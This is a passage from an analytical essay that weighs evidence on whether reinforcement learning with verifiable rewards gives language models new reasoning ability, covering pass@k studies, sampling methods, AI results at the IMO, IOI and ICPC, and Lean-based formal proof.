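Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. They trained on 2,000 competition problems and held out 821 similar ones for testing. The results below are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
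|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO, step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| GRPO, step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, the single-attempt score on new problems nearly stopped rising, while the score on the training problems kept rising. With only 2,000 training problems, the plateau is probably due to memorization as much as to any limit of the method. The score at 256 attempts fell on both sets.

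The losses are modest, though, and were not universal early in training. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models slightly outperformed the base model at 256 attempts on MATH500, a separate set of 500 competition problems. One algorithm, Reinforce++, was slightly ahead on all three problem sets. These leads are around one point or less, so they're better evidence of a tie than of new ability, but they don't fit well with the broad claim that base models consistently win at large k.

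Attempts to find a simple cause have had mixed results. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's helped a little, but the base model still scored higher. Training with 32 answers per problem instead of 8 also helped slightly. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model made the score at 128 attempts much worse.

One reply is that such training is too short and too narrow. Liu, Diao and colleagues made this argument with ProRL, a recipe for much longer training on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, with periodic resets of the reference model. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL in *The Invisible Leash?*. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on ProRL, so they were unlikely to be hostile to it.

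One study classified each question by whether the starting model, the trained model, both or neither ever solved it. It allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and up to 16,384 at some puzzles. Over 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. On the 2024 AIME, the first version solved 25 of 30 problems within 8,192 attempts, and its starting model solved 28.

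Some of these gains and losses are luck, since a model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average will miss it in more than a third of runs of that length. But luck affects both models equally and can't easily explain more than three losses for every gain. Of the 48 new successes, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits Liu and colleagues' view that training helps most where the starting model has had little practice. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version of ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts shown.

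The puzzles also show how valuable sharpening can be. On hard graph-coloring problems, the starting model succeeded on 12% of single attempts and ProRL on 96%, but both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

The ProRL comparison is harder to interpret because its starting model was not strictly a base model. It was a small model that had already learned from R1's solutions through distillation, so it had less left to discover. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues started from an ordinary base model and used the same dataset for both reinforcement learning and imitation. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning model led by 40.8% to 36.0% with one attempt, but the imitating model led by 66.9% to 55.2% with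 256. Imitation widened the range of problems the model could solve while reinforcement learning narrowed it, which somewhat weakens the case for RLVR as an answer to the imitation ceiling.

### Whether a correct answer is enough

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k is the wrong measure because it gives full credit to a right answer reached through wrong reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both the chain of thought and the final answer are correct.

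The researchers compared DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model, allowing up to 1,024 attempts. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead at every k on the stricter measure. Because there were too many solutions for people to read, the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge the chains of thought and checked some of its verdicts by hand.

Their explanation starts from the fact that the reward in RLVR ignores the reasoning altogether. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α and flawed reasoning does so with probability β, where α is larger. If a share q of the attempts is correctly reasoned, the average reward is μ = qα + (1 − q)β. With σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantages in a large group are

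correct reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − q)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −q(α − β)/σ.

The average advantage is always positive for correct reasoning and negative for flawed reasoning. With q = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the values are +1.42 and −0.16. Training therefore favors correct reasoning even though the check covers only the answer.

The derivation is right given its assumptions, but it doesn't show that the training creates ability. If q is zero, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. If q is small but positive, the result describes what critics call sharpening, applied to good reasoning instead of good answers. The result also holds only on average, so it allows for particular wrong arguments that happen to produce right answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests experimentally how much a model's answer depends on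 the written reasoning and whether another model can recover the answer from that reasoning. It concludes that rewarding outcomes alone is not enough to secure either property.

The CoT-Pass@K results are stronger evidence than the theorem. They suggest that part of the base model's late recovery in mathematics comes from guesses. Guessing can't explain the recovery in programming, where a guess would have to pass the tests. The evidence on programming is mixed, though, because Wen and colleagues cite another team's trained model that kept a lead on a recent set of programming problems. Some of the difference may come from how well the starting model had already learned that kind of problem.

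### Getting the improvement without training

If training merely sharpens the base model, sharpening it directly should give the same result. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They sampled complete answers in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability the base model gives to answer x and α = 4, so an answer that was twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable.

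This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose that opening A leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, while opening B leads to three different solutions with probability 0.2 each, and that α = 2 for simple arithmetic. Lowering the temperature favors B, because it weights the openings by their total probabilities, giving 0.6² = 0.36 for B and 0.4² = 0.16 for A. Sharpening over complete answers favors A, because it weights each solution separately, giving 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for B. The sampler thus favors an opening that leads to one likely solution over an opening that leads to many less likely ones.

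No computer can list every possible answer to work out the exact probabilities, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios between them. The program writes part of an answer, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability

min{1, [p(x′)^α × g(x|x′)] / [p(x)^α × g(x′|x)]},

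where g(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current version is x. After ten such steps, it extends the answer and starts again. The procedure needs no known answers, no check and no training, but it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with this sampling method and 78.5% after GRPO training. On programming problems, which the GRPO training had not covered, the method scored 57.3% and the trained model 53.7%. With many attempts at each MATH500 problem, the method also solved more problems than the trained model and as many as the base model with ordinary sampling.

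That is a striking result for a method that involves no training, but two details weaken it. Lowering the temperature alone raised the base model's score to 69.0%, an increase about two thirds as large as GRPO's, so the ordinary baseline understated what the model could do. The sampler's largest lead over GRPO also came on a model that GRPO had made worse at programming. On Phi-3.5-mini, GRPO barely changed the mathematics score and lowered the programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, while the sampler reached 73.2%.

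*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, is further evidence that the base model supplies much of the improvement. They trained models with deliberately uninformative rewards, including random ones, and Wu and colleagues note that models can benefit even from these. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from habits the model already had, which the training happened to strengthen. Correct rewards may still do more, but a higher benchmark score is weak evidence that a model learned from having its answers checked.

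### What a few changed decisions can do

The most informative test of the sampling result so far is Zhang, Lu and colleagues' *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which used newer models and harder problems. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO, which raised its single-attempt score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Karan and Du's sampler, with the same sharpening settings and the same length limit as the trained model, gave no consistent benefit on these problems. On the 2024 AIME problems, it scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the trained model. On the easier MATH500, it recovered 18% to 27% of the training gain across three models.

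The team then built a hybrid that compares the base model's most probable token with the trained model's at each position. If the two match, the base model generates the next token as usual; otherwise, the hybrid uses the trained model's most probable token. The two differed at only about 4% of positions, yet the hybrid scored 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from training.

Some of these choices are simple. The trained model begins its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. The rest was harder to copy. The trained model also writes "Wait" much more often than the base model, but a rule that inserted "Wait" after formulas cut the score to 4.5%. Stopping to check apparently helps only at the right moment, which a fixed rule can't identify.

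This does not fit well with the idea that training only makes the model choose the tokens it already considered most likely more often. When the program used the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening, it scored 14.7%, compared with the hybrid's 18.4%. But sharpening over whole answers can also favor a token that is not the most likely one at that point, as the example with openings A and B shows. The sampler may therefore have failed on the AIME partly because it searched poorly. Under the length limit, it left 22% of answers unfinished or without a result, compared with 12% for ordinary sampling. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) reports better results from rewriting answers at points where the model is uncertain instead of at random ones, although a related change did not help Zhang, Lu and colleagues.

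The hybrid also helps separate the value of what a model learned from its loss of variety. After 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model had each solved about 61.5% of the problems, while the hybrid had solved 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model probably isn't. This second lead suggests that the decisions the trained model learned are more useful than its own score over many attempts implies. The researchers rightly don't claim that the training created new reasoning paths, because the hybrid is a third system with abilities of its own.

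### Tasks on which the starting model fails

The strongest evidence that the training creates ability would be success on a task that the starting model can't do at all. Standard competition problems are poorly suited to this test because base models were trained on so much similar mathematics.

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that evaluates expressions from right to left. The model's earlier training had included some Q, but it solved 0.0% of 136 test problems, and only 3.1% of its programs were valid Q. GRPO raised the share of valid programs to 89.1% but the share of solved problems to only 5.0%.

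They then placed two solved examples before half of the training problems and gradually removed them. After this training, the model solved 26.3% of the test problems without examples. The untrained model solved only 0.4% even when it was shown examples, so the improvement came from practice and not from the examples alone.

This is a real gain in the model's practical ability, but it doesn't refute Yue and colleagues. The 0.0% is an average over five single attempts, and nobody gave the starting model 1,000 tries per problem. The reward also gave partial credit for each test a program passed, so the model could learn from programs that were still wrong. With a strict reward of 1 or 0, most groups would have contained no success, and the model would have learned nothing from them. The examples also brought back some human guidance, which premise 1 is meant to do without.

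Models might also reach new solutions by combining steps that they can already perform. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR builds complex reasoning in this way, by making the model more reliable at simple sub-tasks that it can already sometimes solve. For example, if a problem needs 20 independent steps and the model gets each right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so no realistic test of the base model would find a solution. If practice on easier problems raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem about once in eight attempts. The complete solution is then new for practical purposes, even though training only improved steps the model could already perform. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also cite *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), whose full title states the same thesis,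 that models gain new skills by combining old ones.

The calculation depends on a supply of easier problems that exercise the same steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes that standard RLVR has no good way past the base model's boundary, because the problems that most require new reasoning produce no reward. A curriculum is meant to lead the model to those problems through ones of intermediate difficulty. Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero such a progression automatically, but for language models somebody has to construct it. This is possible only if the hard problem breaks down into steps that easier problems share, and a proof that depends on one unprecedented idea may not break down in this way.

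### A base model's limit is not a human limit

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. Wen and colleagues explain that the cost of training has kept most studies to models with at most 32 billion parameters. Many of the experiments use the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues had found unusual training behavior in Qwen models, so Agashe and colleagues also tested Llama models on their puzzles. The leading laboratories start from stronger base models and can run far more reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found smaller net losses in two 14-billion-parameter models than in ProRL. Each lost 23 questions, while one gained 16 and the other gained 8. The problem may be milder in larger models, or they may just have had fewer questions left to gain or lose.

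Even if the most pessimistic reading is correct and reinforcement learning only sharpens existing ability, a trained model could still exceed the imitation ceiling. That ceiling concerns what people can do, and a base model's rare outputs may be better than anything a person would write. Pass@k results don't rule this out, because they compare a trained model with its own base model rather than with people.

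A program that picks every token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 can produce any 1,000-token proof, including those no mathematician has found, each with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model, too, ordinarily gives some positive probability to every finite text. In that sense, training can never add a solution that was not already there, and the fact that a base model "contains" a proof is no evidence of its ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem and answer that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical to run.

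That answer is right, and it makes the question one of probability rather than principle. If a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, it makes sense to say that it already had the ability and training made it reliable. If the base model would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts and the trained model succeeds half the time, it would be unreasonable to say that the ability was already there. There is no sharp line between these cases, and the word *sharpening* covers changes of very different importance.

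Whether reinforcement learning can pass the imitation ceiling depends on whether solutions beyond human reach are common enough for a search to find them. Suppose that once in 100,000 attempts, a base model produces a proof that no person could have found. A reliable check can pick out that attempt, and training can then make similar attempts more frequent. This only sharpens an ability the model already had, but the trained model is still superhuman at that task. If the proof turns up once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, the search will never find it in practice, and only training on easier problems first could make it common enough to find.

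An ability can also be new to a model without being beyond what people can do. The model that learned to program in Q gained an ability that its starting model lacked in practice, but human programmers had been writing Q for years.

The loss of variety may therefore matter more for discovery than for everyday use. Training that concentrates on the approaches most likely to work helps a great deal when someone wants a reliable answer to a routine problem. But an unsolved problem with a good check needs only one success, however many attempts fail, so a model that has dropped its more unusual approaches may be the worse tool. On the 2024 AIME, ProRL's starting model did better than the trained model when each had 8,192 attempts.

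Premise 2 is therefore stronger than the answer to the imitation ceiling requires, and it has weak support as a general claim about today's training methods. In familiar mathematics, the training mostly makes the model more likely to reach solutions it could already produce, and the model often loses some that it rarely produced. In less familiar tasks, the training has probably brought some solutions into practical reach for the first time. But RLVR could pass the human level without creating new ability in the strict sense, if the base model sometimes produces superhuman work and a check can recognize it. Premise 3 concerns whether the base model does produce such work.

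## Contest results in mathematics and programming

Premise 3 is that the results surpass those of the best humans. In a contest, people and programs work on the same new problems under the same scoring rules. How much a win means depends on who else entered, and most of the contests below are for students.

### From o1 to o3

OpenAI's announcement of o1 reported its results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. The model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-4o, an earlier model without this kind of training, solved 12%. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The 93% score would have put o1 among the top 500 students in the country. Four months later, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% with one attempt per problem.

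Programming contests measure skill on a finer scale. Codeforces, a website that hosts live contests, gives its competitors Elo ratings, and some of the world's best programmers take part. OpenAI estimated ratings for its models by simulating past contests. It also entered a system, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Contestants have ten hours to solve six problems worth 100 points each, and may submit up to 50 programs per problem. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

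| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile | IOI 2024, 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | – |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th | – |
| o1-ioi, no selection strategy | 1,807 | 93rd | 156 |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2,214 | 98th | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8th | 395.64 |

To build o1-ioi, OpenAI gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming and added a hand-designed procedure for choosing what to submit. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. It wrote test inputs, ran the candidates on them, and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and the candidates' test results, and submitted programs from the best groups. Grouping works for much the same reason as a majority vote, since correct programs usually agree on every input and programs with different bugs rarely do.

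This strategy added almost 60 points, but the resulting score of 213 was still only average among the contestants. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The system had therefore already generated programs good enough for a gold medal but failed to select them.

OpenAI then tested o3 without the hand-made procedure. The model wrote 1,024 programs per problem from the ordinary problem statement, and OpenAI won gold by submitting the 50 for which o3 had used the most computation. During training, o3 had learned its own way to check fast programs that were hard to verify. It often wrote a slow, simple program for the same problem and compared the outputs.

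OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning had made the human-designed strategy unnecessary. That fairly describes the result, but the comparison wasn't controlled, because OpenAI trained o3 with far more computation and more recent data, and ran it on the olympiad problems after the contest. OpenAI reports that the problems postdate the training data and that a search found no copies of them. About one Codeforces competitor in 500 still had a higher rating than o3, so it was not superhuman at competitive programming.

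### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) write full proofs, which experts mark. Each country sends up to six students who have not yet started university. They get three problems in each of two sessions of four and a half hours, and each problem is worth seven points. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached a silver-medal score with systems that worked in formal languages and needed two to three days.

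In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had scored 35 out of 42 points on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed to solve problem 6.

The International Mathematical Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions by the criteria they used for students, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). OpenAI hired its own graders. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on the scores, according to OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, whose announcement appears in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025).

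Before the contest, Joseph Myers had argued in a discussion with Kevin Buzzard (Myers and Buzzard, 2025) that a fair comparison requires the olympiad's own marking schemes, which are not public. The schemes matter most for partial credit, and OpenAI published five solutions that it claimed were complete. But five complete solutions score 35 points, which was exactly the gold threshold, so losing one point for a gap in a proof would have lowered the result to silver.

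Even official grading covers only the answers. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisation could not validate the methods, the amount of computation or whether people had helped. Small hints can matter a great deal. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that including the number 6 anywhere in the prompt for problem 4 would alone have counted as cheating. Luong and Lockhart disclose that Google DeepMind gave its model general tips on approaching IMO problems, which is milder help, but outsiders cannot check how general the tips were.

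The models' score of 35 points was excellent but not exceptional among human contestants. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* list 630 contestants and 72 gold medals, so about one contestant in nine did at least as well as the models. A blog post that the Hacker News user ilreb quotes counts 46 students with exactly 35 points, which leaves 26 who beat both models. Five contestants scored a perfect 42, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) show that three of the six British students matched the models on every problem, with full marks on the first five and zero on the last.

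Both laboratories credited reinforcement learning, but neither described a reward. Google DeepMind used new reinforcement learning techniques on data that included theorem proving, and gave the model selected high-quality solutions. OpenAI's Noam Brown, whom Willison also quotes, said that the company's model was not built for the IMO but used new general-purpose techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. He said it thought for hours, where o1 had thought for seconds. Brown contrasted proofs, which take experts hours to grade, with the AIME's numerical answers. If the training rewarded proofs in ordinary language, the check must have involved more than comparing answers with a key. The result is therefore good evidence for reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence for RLVR in particular.

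Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result reveals little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. The distribution of human scores fits this description. The blog post that ilreb quotes notes that 35 was the most common score, which is rare for a gold-medal score.

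Still, a system that can solve some problems of a given difficulty won't necessarily solve five out of five. *AI for Mathematics* (Gadgil, 2025) reports that when the research group MathArena tested publicly available models on the same exam, the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31%. That is about 13 points, below the bronze threshold of 19. The experimental models were therefore far more reliable than anything the public could use that month, though Epoch AI may be right that the contest revealed no new peak of ability.

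### Programming finals in 2025

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university students compete in teams of three that share one computer. At the 2025 World Finals, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. A solution earned credit only if it passed every hidden test.

OpenAI reported that its system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, where the best human team solved 11. Google DeepMind's system solved 10, which would have placed it second among the teams, according to Lin and Cheng (2025) in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. The DeepMind system ran several copies of the model, which proposed programs, tested them and revised them using one another's attempts.

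One of the ten was Problem C, which no team solved. It asks how to set a network of ducts, each of which can be open, closed or partly open, so that liquid fills a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible. There are infinitely many settings, so a program can't try them all. Gemini first gave each reservoir a weight for how much the flow should favour it. Once the weights are fixed, a standard technique called dynamic programming finds the best setting of the ducts. The minimax theorem then turns the original problem into a search for the weights that constrain the flow most. The function to be searched is bowl-shaped, so the program can close in on its lowest point by repeatedly discarding part of the range.

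Gemini solved this problem in less than half an hour, while the best student teams in the world did not solve it within the same five-hour limit. The problem is still within human ability, because the people who set it had a solution. Teams also had to choose which of the 12 problems to work on, so some may have given this one little time.

Open models followed within months. At the 2025 informatics olympiad, 28 of 330 students won gold, with at least 438.30 points, according to the International Olympiad in Informatics. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached that level on the same problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. Their system generated many programs and selected among them, much as o1-ioi had. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a much smaller model that scored 439.28 with up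 to 2,000 generated answers and 507.66 with up to 5,000. Both tests took place after the contest, so they are weaker evidence than a live entry, but other researchers can examine the methods.

### Perfect and winning scores in 2026

In July 2026, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores on that year's IMO problems, Huawei with a system called Celia and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) with dots-note-3.0. Seven of the 666 human contestants in Shanghai had full marks.

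The Standard reports that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that it had allowed no human intervention and that the olympiad's organisers had graded its solutions. Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026) also cites the company for the claim about grading. The perfect scores are plausible but somewhat less well documented than Google DeepMind's 2025 score, which the IMO's president publicly confirmed.

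They were probably not unusual for leading models by then. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and said that all four scored 42. His test was informal, so it is weaker evidence than grading by IMO coordinators. If the result is roughly right, models went in one year from missing the hardest problem to getting perfect scores, and the contest could no longer measure further improvement.

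The best student at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) scored only 498.27 out of 600. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report that their NVIDIA system scored 535.4 on the same problems. They believe it is the first AI system to outscore the best contestant on any IOI problem set.

The system ran during the contest, before the problems became public, with no internet access and the contestants' limits on time and submissions. It was not an official entry, and nobody from the olympiad supervised it. In five later repeats of the test, a more general version of the system averaged 521.72, but its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the lead over the top student did not hold in every run.

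The system worked in five rounds on each problem. In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote 200 programs, and the system chose ten that differed from one another and submitted them. The prompt for the next round included the official scores for each part of the problem and some of the better programs. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs, and the system tested them on model-generated inputs, then chose the final ten. In total, the model wrote about 1,800 programs per problem, and the system submitted 50. This system, the first to beat the top student, again used a hand-designed strategy, although OpenAI had found in 2025 that o3 could win gold without one.

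Reinforcement learning contributed less to this result than one might expect from premise 2. Ficek and colleagues lacked the resources for programming-specific reinforcement learning on their largest model, so they fine-tuned it on solutions written by another model, GLM-5.2. Their starting model had already been trained with RLVR. They tried both methods on a smaller model. Fine-tuning raised its single-attempt score on the 2025 olympiad from 21.7% to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning then added only 1.8 points. Without the fine-tuning, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score from 21.7% to 24.9%.

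The teacher averaged 66.0% on single attempts at the 2025 problems, or about 396 points, below that year's gold threshold. The student model scored 59.4%, and a compressed version that the team used in the live contest for speed scored 52.8%. So the system beat the best contestant by using the official scores to guide a search through the output of a model that was well short of gold on one attempt. This is evidence that a system can overcome the imitation ceiling by exceeding the source its model imitates, provided something can check the attempts.

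### What forecasters expected

These results came sooner than most people had predicted. In early 2022, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano recorded their odds that an AI would win gold at the IMO by 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Yudkowsky expected AI progress to be more sudden than Christiano did, and they meant the bet to help test that disagreement.

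Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate, but one event is limited evidence for choosing between two forecasters who may both have thought it unlikely. He gave it at least twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had trusted both equally, and who took their probabilities to be exactly 16% for Yudkowsky and 8% for Christiano, should afterwards favour Yudkowsky by two to one.

Expectations had risen by 2025, but the gold-medal score still exceeded them. Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that the best general-purpose models could solve two of the six problems on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a similar contest. Brown said that the score surprised many researchers even inside OpenAI. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that few mathematicians had expected the programs to get so good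 so quickly. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Mint that in 2021 he would have called the next five years of progress crazy.

In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold*, Marcus pointed out that the skills the IMO tests are far from the most important ones in research. He also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. In October 2026, Mint reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems and then several hundred other open problems. If those results hold up, Schmidt was much closer to being right than Marcus allowed, though the evidence for that comes from research and could not have come from an olympiad score.

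### What a contest result can establish

An IMO gold medal marks the level of the world's best school students. Professional mathematicians cannot enter, and the informatics olympiad likewise excludes adult programmers. NVIDIA's system outscored the top student there, but some adults might well have scored higher, so the result does not show that the system is superhuman at that contest. Codeforces is closer to an open competition, and o3's published rating there was still below those of some human competitors.

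A model with full marks at the 2026 IMO tied with seven students. Its score would have been the same whether it had barely finished the paper or could have solved much harder problems. The contest therefore shows that the leading models are at least as good as its best contestants on such problems, but not whether they are better.

Contamination, where test problems or their answers appear in the training data, was a serious concern with older benchmarks. It is less serious here because the main contests used new problems. Ficek and colleagues have the best protection because they ran their system before the problems were published, so it can't have memorised them. OpenAI restricted its Codeforces tests to contests held after its training data ended.

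A model that has not seen a contest's problems may still have learned from similar ones. Contest problems fall into familiar families, and developers deliberately train models on those families. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems, many from the past two decades of 16 competitions. A model could therefore get a good contest score by recombining known techniques very well, which is about the most that the skill version of the imitation ceiling allows.

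One reply is that human contestants also practise on past papers. This makes the comparison with students fairer, although a model can practise on far more problems than any student. Comparing models with one another gives a better reply. Every developer had access to published olympiad problems and solutions in 2025, yet the public models that MathArena tested did not reach bronze on a paper where two experimental models reached gold. Access to similar problems can't explain that difference unless the experimental models had much better collections of them. Google DeepMind's selected solutions may have given its model that advantage, but OpenAI said its model had no IMO-specific training.

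The machines also had far more computing power than the human contestants. NVIDIA's team used up to 760 of the company's processors at once, and Ficek and colleagues describe their result as a comparison of systems under the same time limit, not as one with equal resources. A time limit restricts a program that can try hundreds of approaches in parallel much less than it restricts a person. OpenAI did not say how much computation its IMO model used.

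The contests don't support the claim that a model reasons more efficiently than a talented teenager. The imitation ceiling, however, is a claim about what a model trained on human text can produce at all, regardless of how much computation it uses. Extra attempts help only if the system can recognise a good one. In programming, the judge's scores help with that during the contest. The IMO gives no such feedback, so OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems had to choose their final proofs without knowing how the graders would mark them.

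Contest problems themselves impose a limit that more computing power can't remove. In the announcement discussed in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, Wei estimated that top humans need about 0.1 minutes for a school arithmetic problem, ten minutes for an AIME problem and 100 minutes for an IMO problem. The mathematician Daniel Litt, in a comment that Willison (2025) reposted, observed that high-quality research takes months or years. Unlike a researcher working on an open problem, an olympiad contestant also knows before starting that a solution exists, that it is short enough to find in an afternoon, and that it needs no new theory.

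## Formal proof, where a computer checks every step

Graders can miss a gap in a well-written proof, and the DeepSeek team left proofs out of R1's training because it was too hard to tell whether they were correct. A *proof assistant* avoids this difficulty. People or models write the proof in a formal language, and a computer checks every step. AI developers mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013 and the nonprofit Lean FRO now develops.

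In Lean, both the statement and the proof are code. This theorem says that if x = y and z = y, then x = z:

```
theorem chain (x y z : Nat) (h : x = y) (k : z = y) : x = z := by
  rw [h]
  exact k.symm
```

The first line declares three natural numbers, names the two assumptions h and k, and ends with the claim. The other lines are *tactics*, commands that change the goal, which is Lean's term for what remains to be proved. The goal starts as x = z. The first tactic uses h to replace x with y, which leaves y = z. Assumption k states z = y, so the second tactic reverses it and finishes the proof. If the last line were "exact k", Lean would report an error because the goal is y = z, not z = y.

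*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that Lean treats each statement as a type, meaning a kind of data, and each proof as an expression of that type. A small program called the *kernel* checks a proof by confirming that the expression has the stated type. Tactics can be elaborate programs with bugs, but they only build the expression, so a reader who trusts the kernel does not have to trust the tactics or whoever chose them.

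Most proofs build on a shared library called Mathlib. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, count more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs in it. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the library contained over two million lines by 2025.

### Why a proof checker suits reinforcement learning

Models write many wrong proofs that sound persuasive, but these earn no reward when Lean checks them. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind test on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which only 6.5% of 200 graded AI solutions were meaningfully correct.

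The reward also requires no human solution or answer key, because a prover can attempt both a statement and its negation, and the kernel will confirm whichever proof succeeds. In rare cases neither can be proved, because the statement is independent of Lean's axioms. Formal proof therefore satisfies premise 1 more fully than R1-Zero's training did, though people still supply most of the statements.

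Proofs also cover far more of mathematics than checkable answers do. A program can test a proposed graph or polynomial directly, but Adamczewski (2026) points out in *OEIS Open* that the vast majority of open problems require a proof of a general statement, with no such object to test.

### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

AlphaProof was the first prominent system to train on this kind of reward at scale. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a pre-trained language model combined with the AlphaZero algorithm. The company published the full method in Nature in November 2025. Kripner and Straka have since built an open system that closely follows AlphaProof's search method but uses less than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

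People had written too few formal proofs for a model to learn much by imitation, so Google DeepMind fine-tuned its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Gemini translated only the statements, and AlphaProof had to find the proofs. Translation errors probably did limited harm at this stage, because a system can still learn from an altered statement by proving or disproving it.

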